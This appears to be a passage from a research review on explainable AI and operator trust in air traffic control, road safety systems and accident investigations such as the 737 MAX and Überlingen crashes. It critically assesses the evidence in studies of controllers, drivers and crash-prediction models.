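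Controllers can learn this most easily for false warnings, because they see the warning and then see that nothing happens. When the tool misses a conflict, they have nothing on the screen to learn from unless a colleague or another tool catches it. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that air traffic control is safe even though its tools are not completely dependable, but they do not report how often controllers dismissed a genuine warning.

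Controllers also pass on tips to each other about what a tool is good for. They work in watches, groups of about 15 who share the same shifts, and one controller said that different watches use the same equipment in different ways. Researchers who test a display on a single watch may therefore also be testing that watch's habits.

Some of the knowledge concerns how the tools work. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) mentions that conflict detection relies on the instructions controllers have already issued. A controller who knows this would presumably be wary of a prediction about an aircraft that is not flying as instructed.

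Controllers adjust their trust in colleagues in a similar way. They take shortcuts and leave more unsaid with someone whose style they know, and work more formally with someone who has just qualified. They give even an unfamiliar colleague some initial trust because the training system has certified that person, but a software agent has no such certificate.

### Agents judged by the standards for trainees

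Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. It develops agents that might one day recommend instructions to controllers, and tests them in a detailed simulation of UK airspace. In an early trial that Karp and Iannotta describe in *Aerospace America*, an agent handled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London. Controllers handled the layer above and then commented on the agent's work. Controllers' comments have also revealed faults in the simulation, such as a sector with the wrong shape.

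Carvell and colleagues assessed agents with an adapted version of the exams that NATS gives its new trainees. The trainees' first course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector. Instructors watched each agent handle three 30-minute exercises and wrote a report on each. A certified assessor then used the reports to grade four skills. The adapted exam left out radio communication and human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after mistakes.

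The two agents were Hawk, whose rules come from interviews with experts and from training materials, and Falcon, which searches for efficient plans.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
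| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon never let two aircraft come closer than the minimum, but it failed on safety because the assessors applied the trainees' rule that aircraft must stay apart even without further instructions. If two aircraft will pass 6 miles apart only because the agent plans to turn one of them in two minutes, they will keep converging if the radio is blocked at that moment. The agent would still get full marks on a test that only counted losses of separation, as long as the turn came on time.

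The developers could also see from the written comments what to fix. In January, Hawk failed three times to get an aircraft to its agreed exit level, and the assessor noted that it had not tried putting one of the aircraft into an orbit to lose height. The developers then revised Hawk, and in the August exam every aircraft reached its exit level. If that exam reused the January exercises, some of the improvement may be specific to them.

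Instructors agreed fairly well on what good controlling looks like. At least seven independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by software agents. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.64, and the instructors scored the agents as consistently as the humans. An exam like this could eventually give software something comparable to a controller's certificate. But an opaque agent could pass, because the exam does not test whether anyone can follow the software's reasoning.

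### What controllers made of Hawk and Falcon

Procter and colleagues asked controllers to comment aloud while the same two agents handled simulated traffic. The researchers had chosen what to display after talking with controllers. Both displays circled the aircraft that the agent treated as relevant and listed its instructions, and Falcon's display also showed its plans. Hawk does not plan beyond its next instruction, but controllers could judge from the list whether it was behaving as if it had a plan.

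In one case, Hawk circled an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster one was coming up behind it. The controllers objected that the gap was closing at only 12 knots and that TomJet had never mattered. The circle let them trace Hawk's excessive caution to an early step in its reasoning, where it had counted an aircraft it should have ignored. Without the circle, they might have noticed the caution but blamed the wind, the route or a different aircraft. A developer could then, for instance, make the rule depend on how soon the gap will close.

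The assessors in the trainee exam had criticised Hawk for nearly the opposite fault, listing six failures to ensure separation. Both criticisms can be right, because a set of rules can be too strict about slow catch-ups and too lax elsewhere.

The circles did not explain all of Hawk's decisions. Hawk kept flight AKK8 on an assigned heading when the controllers would have let it resume its own navigation, and they could not work out why. Circling relevant aircraft explains a decision only if another aircraft is the reason for it. Hawk follows rules, so a line of text naming the rule it was applying might have helped, but the researchers did not test this.

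Falcon's plans gave the controllers more information but also more to interpret. A controller can check one of Hawk's instructions against the few aircraft that Hawk has circled. In a Falcon plan, a detour that looks pointless for one aircraft may make room for another in the same group, and a group of six has 15 pairs to keep apart. The plans may also look unfamiliar because, according to Carvell and colleagues, Falcon is more likely to seek highly optimised paths than the orderly, repeatable methods that trainees learn. A controller can check a familiar method quickly but has to work through an unusual plan step by step.

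The agents differed in both how they planned and how many lines they put on the screen, so the sessions cannot show how much each difference contributed to the difficulty with Falcon.

Controllers did not necessarily trust an agent they understood. One said they became more negative after an agent twice failed to act early on a pair of aircraft. Because the agent's behaviour was visible, the controller could recognise a habit and judge it poor practice. Lower trust may be appropriate in such a case, as Chen and colleagues argued when they proposed the SAT model. But some objections concerned professional style as well as safety, such as the complaint that Hawk was "over controlling" AKK8. A controller might therefore reject safe advice from an agent they understand well.

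Procter and colleagues do not give the number of controllers or count their comments, and they ran no comparison sessions without the circles and plans. The TomJet case is good evidence that such a display can expose a fault, but it does not show how often this would happen.

### A replay for training and a simpler screen for work

A fuller record of an agent's decisions might have resolved the question about AKK8. Kent and colleagues have prototyped two displays for Mallard, their rule-based agent for airspace with fixed routes. One is a history that controllers can replay step by step. For each predicted conflict, it shows the type, the remedy Mallard chose from a ranked list, and the resulting change of plan.

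Mallard classifies a conflict partly by whether the two aircraft have similar speeds or one is faster. If it reacted too strongly when one aircraft was slowly catching up with the other, a controller could replay the history to see which category it had used. The controller could then tell whether the fault lay in the classification or in the choice of remedy.

Kent and colleagues consider this much detail an unnecessary burden during routine work. Their other display shows the proposed flight paths, the points where instructions will be due, the instructions ready to issue, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. Controllers could still call up the reasoning behind a decision.

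Kent and colleagues have not yet tested how well either display works for controllers. UK controllers and instructors have talked through Mallard's logic using example scenarios and found that it broadly matched their own reasoning. The result is encouraging for the simple cases they saw, but it does not show that controllers could follow a long chain of linked conflicts.

### When controllers say they want an explanation

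A controller in the Stuff article liked the idea of an agent that makes suggestions, provided it could show why they were good. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, for two to three and a half hours each, to find out when they would need such reasons. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which software advised turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. For each of 11 goals, they said whether they would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation. The table covers seven of the goals.

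| Situation | Controllers who needed an explanation (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 |
| Learning from the advice | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 |
| Doubting a new system | 1, and 2 more on request |
| Agreeing with the advice | 0, though 1 wanted the option |

The controllers' unanimous answer about reports is weak evidence of a need during live control. Much of what they wanted was help with paperwork, such as transcripts, replays and references to regulations. Two liked the idea that software could write the report in a way that protected them, but an explanation written to protect a controller may not accurately describe why the software gave its advice. The controllers also tended to rank safety as the most important goal and reports and conversations with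 supervisors as the least important, although the differences were not statistically significant (p = .098).

Only half of the participants said they would need an explanation when they disagreed with the software's advice. Some had no use for reasons once they had rejected the advice, or did not want to spend time analysing them. Another thought an explanation could completely change their decision, particularly if the software had detected something they had missed. Fennedy and colleagues do recommend explanations when controllers disagree with advice, and Cartocci and colleagues cite the study as showing that they are especially valuable in that situation.

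Explanations also seemed unlikely to reduce distrust. Five of the eight controllers thought explanations were unnecessary when they doubted a new system, and one pointed out that a person who distrusts the system will probably distrust its explanations too. This fits the observations in UK operations rooms, where controllers came to trust a tool largely by using it.

For live work, one participant suggested a "Why?" button that would show a short text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar. Project Bluebird's researchers arrived at a similar display through their own discussions with controllers.

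That preference may come partly from training. The participants recalled instructors pausing the simulator, pointing at the radar screen and explaining what had gone wrong. Some instructors relied on calculations and others on instinct, and they found it hard to explain skills that had become automatic. Controllers therefore learn to expect reasons based on the traffic in front of them, but the reasons they learn vary.

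### Small samples and stated preferences

Samples of this size are better for finding reasons than for estimating how common they are. If 30% of all controllers would notice a particular fault, there is a 94% chance that at least one in a random group of eight would notice it. But when all eight give the same answer, the share of all controllers who would agree could still be as low as 63%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. When they split four to four, it could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. Fennedy and colleagues recruited their participants online, so the group may also be unrepresentative.

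All eight controllers said they would accept advice that matched their own assessment, but people do not always act as they say they would. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) found that 16 professional controllers in a simulator experiment accepted matching advice more often than other advice and responded to it faster. However, TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports that controllers in the same line of research rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own earlier solutions.

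These rejections do not directly contradict the interviews. A controller may prefer a different solution on another day, and then the replay no longer matches their plan. They may also dislike taking advice from any source, even a colleague. Westin and colleagues investigated both explanations, as well as the design of the display, in their 2015 follow-up. But the interview question stated that the advice matched, whereas a controller at work has to recognise the match.

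### Whether transparency can still be a property of the agent

Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers experienced transparency as something they achieved through professional practice. Transparency could still be a property of the agent, because people sometimes need training to detect a property of the thing they are examining. For example, a radiologist needs years of training to see a hairline fracture on an X-ray, even though the fracture is in the patient's bone.

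Legibility is a closer comparison. A handwritten note is legible only to people who know the script, but one note can still be more legible than another. Similarly, an agent and its display could have the capacity to be understood by trained controllers, and the controllers' achievement would be using that capacity. This would reconcile the paper's descriptions of transparency as a property of the agent and as an achievement.

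The sessions provide some evidence that ease of interpretation depends partly on the agent and its display. The controllers brought the same professional knowledge to both agents but found Hawk easier to interpret than Falcon, so their knowledge alone cannot explain the difference.

Procter and Rouncefield's recommendations also assume that transparency depends partly on the agent. In their 2025 paper, they call for agents transparent enough for controllers to learn the agents' trust contours. In their 2026 paper, they call for interfaces that help controllers adjust their trust in real time, so that controllers don't have to do all the adapting themselves. If transparency depended only on the controllers, a supplier could answer every complaint about a confusing agent by recommending more training.

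All the participants were controllers, so the sessions leave open whether one agent can be more transparent than another regardless of who uses it. An experiment could ask both controllers and software engineers to predict the next instruction from Hawk and from Falcon, and to reject bad instructions. If both groups did better with Hawk, a buyer could call Hawk the more transparent agent without specifying the user. If the engineers instead did better with Falcon, which agent was more transparent would depend on the user.

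## Road safety studies of drivers, crash prediction and traffic control rooms

People other than the driver often need explanations of what road safety software reports. Fatigue detection software may report to a police officer, and crash prediction software to operators in a distant control room. These people make different decisions and have very different amounts of time to make them.

| Use | Who needs the explanation | What they need to know | Time available |
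|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the driver | Instructors, employers or police, and the driver under assessment | Which behaviour led to the result, and whether it could be wrong | Minutes at the roadside, longer after a trip |
| Warning the driver or partly driving the car | The driver | What the car is about to do, and what on the road requires it | Seconds |
| Predicting crashes today | Control room staff | Where to look and what might help | Minutes |
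| Predicting crashes over years | Road authorities | Which changes to the road would prevent crashes | Months |

Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, divide users in a similar way. Ordinary users need simple explanations, while trained operators such as pilots need detailed information about their field. Developers need to see how the model works internally, and regulators and insurers need to check that it meets standards. Most drivers are ordinary users, and even a simple message takes time to read. A driver who reads for three seconds at 110 km/h travels about 92 metres.

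### Estimating a driver's workload from the car's movements

Drivers may miss a pedestrian when they have too much to attend to, or react late when they have too little. Brain recordings can help measure this mental workload, but few people would wear electrodes on every trip. Mir Riyanul Islam, who also worked on the take-off delay studies, looked for a way to measure workload that wouldn't require this, as part of his 2024 doctoral thesis at Mälardalen University in Sweden, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Enhancing Transparency in Decision Support Systems*.

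Islam, Barua and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Mutual Information Based Feature Set for Drivers’ Mental Workload Evaluation*, used recordings of young men driving a 2.5-kilometre circuit in Bologna. Twenty took part, but the analysis covers nine. The circuit had an easy stretch on a quiet residential road and a hard one on a busy main road with two roundabouts. Each man drove the circuit in normal traffic and at rush hour. Instruments recorded the car's speed, three measures of its acceleration, and the driver's brain activity, which the researchers reduced to 45 features.

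To combine the car and brain signals, they used mutual information, which measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(E, V) = H(E) − H(E | V)

H(E) is the uncertainty about a brain feature E, measured in bits, and H(E | V) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the car signal V. Suppose the feature is high half the time and the car is slow half the time. The uncertainty about the feature is then 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If the feature is high in 80% of the slow moments and 20% of the fast ones, knowing the speed reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If the feature were unrelated to speed, the mutual information would be 0.

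The method works as follows:

1. Record a driver's brain activity and the car's signals together once.
2. Calculate the mutual information between each of the four car signals and each of the 45 brain features.
3. Combine the 45 values for each car signal into a single weight.
4. On later trips, multiply each new car reading by its weight and give the four results to a classifier, which labels the workload high or low.

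The driver then needs electrodes only for the first recording. After that, the brain data contribute only four fixed multipliers. If the weight for speed is 3, a reading of 40 becomes 120, and a decision tree that split the data at 40 can split it at 120 instead. The most accurate classifier was a random forest, a set of many such trees, so it should do about as well with the raw car signals. Islam and colleagues compared the weighted signals with the brain features but not with the raw signals, so they did not show that mutual information improved the result.

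| Random forest result | Brain features | Weighted car signals |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 82% |
| High workload recognised (of 793 cases) | 636 | 618 |
| Low workload recognised (of 917 cases) | 864 | 783 |

The paper's abstract gives a top accuracy of 94% for workload, but that figure comes from classifying whether the driver had encountered a car or a pedestrian.

Even 82% may be too favourable. The labels "high" and "low" came from the road and the time of day, not from the driver's state at each moment. Only the hard stretch had roundabouts, where a car accelerates sideways, so a classifier could score well by recognising the road. The test cases were also a random tenth of the data from the same nine drivers, so accuracy could be lower for a new driver.

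Islam and colleagues also predicted a workload score between 0 and 1, using a score calculated from the brain recordings as the correct answer. The predictions were off by about 0.16 on average. The drivers' average scores differed by only 0.09 between the easy stretches (0.42) and the hard ones (0.51), so a single prediction could not reliably show whether a stretch was easy or hard.

### Explaining the results to an expert

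Islam, Ahmed and Begum (2021), in *Local and Global Interpretability Using Mutual Information in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used the Bologna recordings again, with mutual information to explain the results. A neural network compressed each two-second brain recording into 32 numbers, and a classifier used these to recognise high and low workload with 89% accuracy. The 32 numbers have no obvious meaning, so a SHAP contribution for one of them would not be useful.

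Islam and colleagues therefore calculated how much information each number shared with familiar brain rhythms at the front and back of the head. They drew the results as a chord diagram, a circle in which ribbons connect related items. A specialist could use it to see, for example, that an influential number is closely related to alpha activity at the back of the head. But this measure, called mutual information, has no plus or minus sign, so the diagram does not show whether more alpha activity raises or lowers that number. The diagrams are for experts and would be of little use to a driver. The researchers left testing with experts and other users to future work.

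Islam, Ahmed and Begum (2023) studied risky and hurried driving in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modelling and Explaining Car Drivers' Behaviour*. Sixteen drivers completed seven laps in a simulator and seven on a matching track at an old airport in Kraków. They had to finish some laps as quickly as possible. The researchers used the instructions for the lap and psychologists' assessments to label each manoeuvre as risky or not, and hurried or not.

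The best accuracy was 98.62% for recognising risk on the track, 87.50% for risk in the simulator, and between 86% and 88% for hurry. All these figures are probably too high. Risky and hurried manoeuvres were in the minority, so the researchers balanced the data with artificial cases that blended similar real ones. Some of these must have been in the test data, because the drivers produced only 19 hurried cases on the track but the track test included 81 hurried cases. A classifier can easily recognise a blend of cases already seen in training.

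SHAP reproduced the classifier's output on risk in 93% of cases, while LIME did so in 53%, barely better than chance. The most influential input for hurry was how much the driver varied the pressure on the accelerator, which an instructor could turn into advice to press it more steadily. For risk it was vertical acceleration, which Islam and colleagues interpret as the front of the car lifting when the driver accelerates suddenly. This is harder to turn into advice because a bump in the road can also cause vertical acceleration.

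They also designed a screen for reviewing simulated drives, with a map of the lap that marks risky manoeuvres with red boxes and hurried ones with orange boxes. Clicking a box shows the inputs that contributed most, so that an expert can suggest how the driver should change. The paper reports no user trial of the screen. The operator is the expert, who has time to replay the lap and can ignore an explanation that makes no sense.

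Mälardalen University's later *FitDrive* project (2021–2025) extended the audience to the police, aiming to give them practical tools for checking drivers' fitness at the roadside. An officer would need to know how far to trust the result, and a professional driver who lost a day's work because of it would need grounds to challenge it.

In *Integration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multimodal Machine Learning for Drivers’ Fitness*, one of the project's publications, Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of fatigue in car data from Spain and Italy. The data had no labels for tired drivers, so they used an algorithm to sort the trips into clusters. They then trained classifiers on the clusters and explained the classifiers with SHAP. SHAP can show why a trip belongs to a cluster, but not whether the driver was tired. The cluster might instead consist of trips in heavy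 traffic, and the SHAP values would look just as convincing.

In *Hybrid Approach for Driver Behavior Analysis with Machine Learning, Feature Optimization*, Shuvo, Tapader and colleagues (2026) analyse driver behaviour with 12,857 rows from the data-sharing website Kaggle. Using existing data saves the expense of recording drivers, but makes it hard to ask them whether an explanation of their behaviour is right.

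### Telling drivers what the car is doing, or why

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) compared ways of telling drivers what an automatically braking car is doing, why, or both. In a simulator at Stanford University, 64 students drove as usual, but the car braked automatically for obstacles such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before the braking, a voice told one group "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead", and a third both in one sentence. The remaining group heard nothing.

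Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, going over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Hearing only the reason made no difference to how often drivers went over the edge, compared with hearing nothing. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive about steering too, although the car controlled only the brakes.

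However, the evidence for safer driving is weak. The researchers measured six aspects of safety, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only road-edge excursions differed significantly. The reported statistics give a p-value of about .011 for that difference, which would not be significant after the usual correction for six tests (p < .0083).

Drivers rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable when it gave the reason, but the combined message, which went with the safest driving, also made them more anxious. Koo and colleagues attribute the anxiety to mental overload, though they did not measure workload. Timing may also have contributed, because "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes about two seconds to say, so the car was probably already braking before the driver heard the reason.

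### Explaining before or after the car acts

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested the timing of explanations. Thirty-two people rode in a simulated car that did all the driving through unexpected events, such as a police vehicle approaching. On one drive the car explained each action seven seconds beforehand, and on another within a second afterwards. On a third it gave the reason and asked permission to act, and on a fourth it explained nothing.

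Participants trusted the car most when it explained its actions in advance. Explanations after the event did not have this benefit, and average trust across the two kinds of explanation was not significantly higher than when the car said nothing. Trust ratings were also no higher when the car asked permission than when it said nothing, and participants considered a car that asked permission less intelligent than one that announced what it would do. Workload and anxiety did not differ significantly between any of the drives.

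Du and colleagues point out that this fits earlier research. In a 2017 experiment by Forster and others, people trusted a car more when it announced its actions in advance. Körber and others found in 2018 that explanations given after a car had asked people to take control did not significantly raise trust, although people felt they understood the reasons better.

Part of the difference in trust may come from the events rather than the timing of the explanations. One of the surprises explained afterwards was a truck that had stopped abruptly, whereas the events explained in advance included a change of route to avoid heavy traffic. An abrupt stop could make people uneasy no matter when the explanation came.

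The car also always acted reasonably, and the participants had instructions not to take control. The experiment therefore measured whether passengers felt comfortable with a competent car, but not whether explanations help a driver notice a mistake. Seven seconds' notice is also not always possible. A car at 110 km/h travels 214 metres in that time, so it can announce a change of route or a queue it has detected far ahead, but not a pedestrian who steps out 40 metres away.

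### Explanations when the driver has to take over

Some cars drive themselves but require the driver to take control when asked. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* reports a 2025 experiment at TU Delft that recreated this at 100 km/h. Participants did a memory task while the car drove, until a request to take over interrupted them. A driver in that position has to look up, work out what is happening and start steering, so reading an explanation would compete with looking at the road.

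Failures without a takeover request are more dangerous, because nothing prompts the driver to look up. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) examines these silent failures in a simulator, with displays that help drivers anticipate what will happen. The experimenters varied the lighting and the hazard's visibility, and recorded drivers' brain and muscle activity and their own ratings. Their statistical models suggest that the displays affected takeovers indirectly, by improving drivers' situation awareness.

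If this is right, designers should judge a display by what drivers notice and expect, and higher trust alone would be a poor sign of success. But the drivers rated their own awareness, and in research on other industries such ratings did not always match direct tests of what people knew. The experimenters also varied the displays rather than awareness itself, so another effect of the displays could explain part of the result.

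Pictures can replace some verbal explanations. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which showing the car's planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. Lights and images on the windscreen that explained where the car would go improved people's experience, but further explanations on a smartphone did not improve it further. Drivers can see a planned path drawn on the road ahead without looking away from the traffic.

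Kong and colleagues draw a related distinction between warning a driver and overriding them. A driver who misjudges the situation may ignore a warning, but one who does not know the system may react unexpectedly when the car intervenes. The car could explain the intervention in more detail after the trip. Du and colleagues' results suggest that this would not raise trust, but it could still help the driver know what to expect next time.

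### When a predictor of crashes is not a cause

Abdulrashid, Chiang and colleagues (2025) present a decision-making framework for managing road transport safety that combines four black-box models, including a neural network, with explanation methods. The predictions are meant to help people act before crashes happen. Road authorities have time to study an explanation, but to choose a measure they need to know what effect it would have, and feature attribution does not show this.

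In a hypothetical network of 100 road sections, 20 have dangerous bends, and the authority has put a speed camera on each of those 20. These sections have 7 crashes a year each and the other 80 have 2, so the average is 3. The model's data include the cameras but not the bends.

| | Section with a camera | Same section without its camera |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 7 crashes a year | 2 crashes a year |
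| What would really happen | 7 crashes a year | 10 crashes a year |

For a road section with a camera, the model predicts 7 crashes a year, and SHAP attributes the 4 crashes above the average to the camera. The sections with cameras have dangerous bends, and each camera prevents 3 crashes a year, so removing the cameras would raise crashes to 10 per section. A planner who read the SHAP attribution as a causal effect would remove the cameras and expect crashes to fall to 2.

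The explanation is accurate because the model relied on the camera. It would pass a deletion test, since removing the camera from the input lowers the prediction by 5 crashes. A counterfactual explanation, such as "without the camera, the prediction would be 2", would be no less misleading. It describes the model correctly, but removing the actual camera from the road would not reduce crashes to 2.

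Adding the bends to the data might not solve the problem. If every dangerous bend has a camera and no other section does, analysts cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of the bends.

The authority could measure how cameras affect crashes by installing them at a random half of its dangerous bends and comparing crashes in the two halves. Comparing the same bends before and after installation is less reliable, because authorities tend to choose sites that have just had a bad year, and crashes there would often fall the next year even without cameras.

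Other inputs need different treatment, even if they contribute equally to a prediction:

| Input | Why it may help to predict crashes | What people could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed camera | Authorities install cameras in dangerous places | Keep it, unless a proper comparison shows that it does not help |
| Rain | Cars need more distance to stop on a wet road | Lower the speed limit while it lasts |
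| Hour of the day | Traffic, darkness and tiredness vary over the day | Schedule patrols, since nobody can change the hour |
| Sudden drop in speed | Drivers may run into the queue, or a crash may have already caused it | Check the cameras at once |

Rain causes crashes, and although nobody can prevent it, an authority can still reduce the harm it does. The hour of the day is useful for planning even though it only stands in for other causes. A list of contributions doesn't show which factors are causes or which ones an authority can act on, so someone who knows the road has to add that information.

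The sudden drop in speed could also make a model look better than it is. If police record a crash ten minutes late, the resulting queue appears in the data before the crash does. The model would then seem to predict a crash that had already happened, and only someone who checked the recorded times would discover the mistake.

### Warnings in the traffic control room

Staff in a traffic control room cannot investigate every warning, because serious crashes are so rare that even a good model produces many false ones. Suppose software checks every section of a motorway network each hour, and a crash follows one check in 10,000. The software gives a warning before 80% of crashes, but also after 5% of the checks that no crash follows. In a million checks, it would give 80 correct warnings and almost 50,000 false ones, or about 625 false warnings for each correct one.

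A list of the factors that contributed to each warning is unlikely to help staff tell false warnings from correct ones, because both may come with the same reasons. For example, all 626 warnings might list rain and heavy traffic. Staff would benefit more from learning where false warnings are common, as air traffic controllers do with their tools. Most false warnings might come from a few faulty detectors or from one junction with a regular evening queue.

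Koo et al. and Du et al. studied people inside a car, so their results are a poor guide to what control room staff need. The flow managers in the TAPAS trials are a closer comparison because they also watch over a whole network, and they wanted to trace a plan's effects down to single flights. Road staff might likewise want to know how a lower speed limit would affect the queue and which detector triggered the warning, but this is a guess until they have tried such a display.

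When a car stops in a lane that carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, 25 more arrive behind it during every minute that control room staff spend deciding whether the model's warning is real. A display that opens the nearest camera would let them check for themselves, and they could read the explanation for the warning after closing the lane.

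## Accident investigations

Accidents happen to people using a system in real work, often after long training or months without trouble. In experiments and simulator trials, by contrast, nobody could get hurt, and researchers usually decided when the software would go wrong. Accidents also involve failures too rare for an experimenter to wait for. Investigators can often recover evidence that interviews would not provide, such as cockpit voice recordings or data on where a driver was looking.

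However, accident investigations lack a comparison case. Suppose a confusing alert appears on 500 flights and 499 crews deal with it. Investigators examine the flight that crashed, and they cannot tell from the wreckage whether a different display would have prevented the crash or would have confused some of the other crews.

Hindsight makes this worse, because anyone who knows that two aircraft collided also knows which signals mattered. A missing alert then looks decisive, and an ignored one looks obvious, but the people involved had to pick those signals out from everything else going on. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Endsley criticised the long history of blaming pilots for accidents, because it does nothing to fix design flaws. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of wrongly blaming the design, since a researcher who looks for a missing display will find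 one in almost any accident.

Investigators can limit hindsight bias by reconstructing events as each person experienced them. *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) does this for a mid-air collision with a timeline from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were less than four months old (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*).

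The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which lowered the nose if a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. By contrast, autopilots typically hand control back to the pilots when their data make no sense, according to a Microsoft magazine column on the software.

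On both flights the sensor gave a falsely high reading. MCAS lowered the nose, the pilots raised it with switches on the control column, and MCAS lowered it again. The pilots could feel the column shaking, which warns of a stall, and could see that their airspeed readings disagreed. The large wheels beside them turned whenever the stabiliser moved, but no message indicated that MCAS was moving it. Boeing's alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which the Indonesian airline had not bought.

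Boeing had designed the MAX to differ as little as possible from the previous 737, partly to limit retraining, and had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, Boeing and the US regulator told pilots to respond by cutting the electric power to the stabiliser and turning the trim wheels by hand. The Ethiopian crew cut the power but were flying too fast to turn the wheels.

In *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe call the accidents "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency". They chose the case because transparency research had paid little attention to crews' operational experience. The first accident fits their reading well, because the pilots were fighting a function that nobody had told them about and that no display identified.

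This interpretation fits the second accident less well, since pilots by then knew about the problem and had a procedure for it. Much of the confusion would also have remained even with a message naming MCAS, because the false sensor reading had set off other alarms before MCAS acted. Regulators did not regard a better display as enough. Before the MAX could fly again, they required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and to limit how often it could act, and they required simulator training for pilots.

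The same aircraft's flight on the evening before the Indonesian crash offers a close comparison. A different crew had the same fault, cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The existing displays could therefore be sufficient, but that crew had the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit. US and French investigators also objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

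### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for both aircraft. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) published the official account, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, in 2004.

Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing routes. Each carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. It works independently of controllers and did not send them its instructions.

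| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alert appears at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe, whose staff then try 11 times to phone Zurich |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | The Zurich computer issues an audible conflict alert, which nobody in the room hears |
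| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS advice, but the controller misses the call |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The controller was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. He was working at two screens with different scales and trying to arrange the late arrival of a third aircraft at another airport. Technicians' changes to the computer system that night had disabled the visual conflict alert and the direct phone lines. The written notice of the work omitted the loss of the alert, and most of the controllers investigators interviewed did not fully know what they lost when the system ran in this reduced mode.

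The BFU concluded that the visual alert would have drawn the controller's attention in time for a simple instruction to keep the aircraft apart. Zurich's failure was to switch off the display that gave this alert without compensating for its loss, for instance by keeping a second controller at work.

The Tupolev's crew had seen the other aircraft on their TCAS screen and heard the spoken command to climb, so the display was not the main problem. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

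The two crews had also learned different rules. The Boeing operator's training followed a US circular that gave clear instructions for responding to a TCAS command. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument. Even the TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. A brighter or louder command would not have helped the Tupolev crew decide which instruction to follow.

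The controller might have acted differently if TCAS advice had appeared on his screen, but it might not have appeared in time. He repeated his instruction seven seconds after TCAS had contradicted it, and his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. According to the BFU, his instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not told the Boeing to descend as well.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

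On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then as a bicycle, switching several times. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It did not allow for pedestrians outside crossings. With 1.2 seconds left it identified a collision risk, but Uber had programmed it to delay its response by a second in case of a false alarm. The employee received an audible warning 0.2 seconds before the impact.

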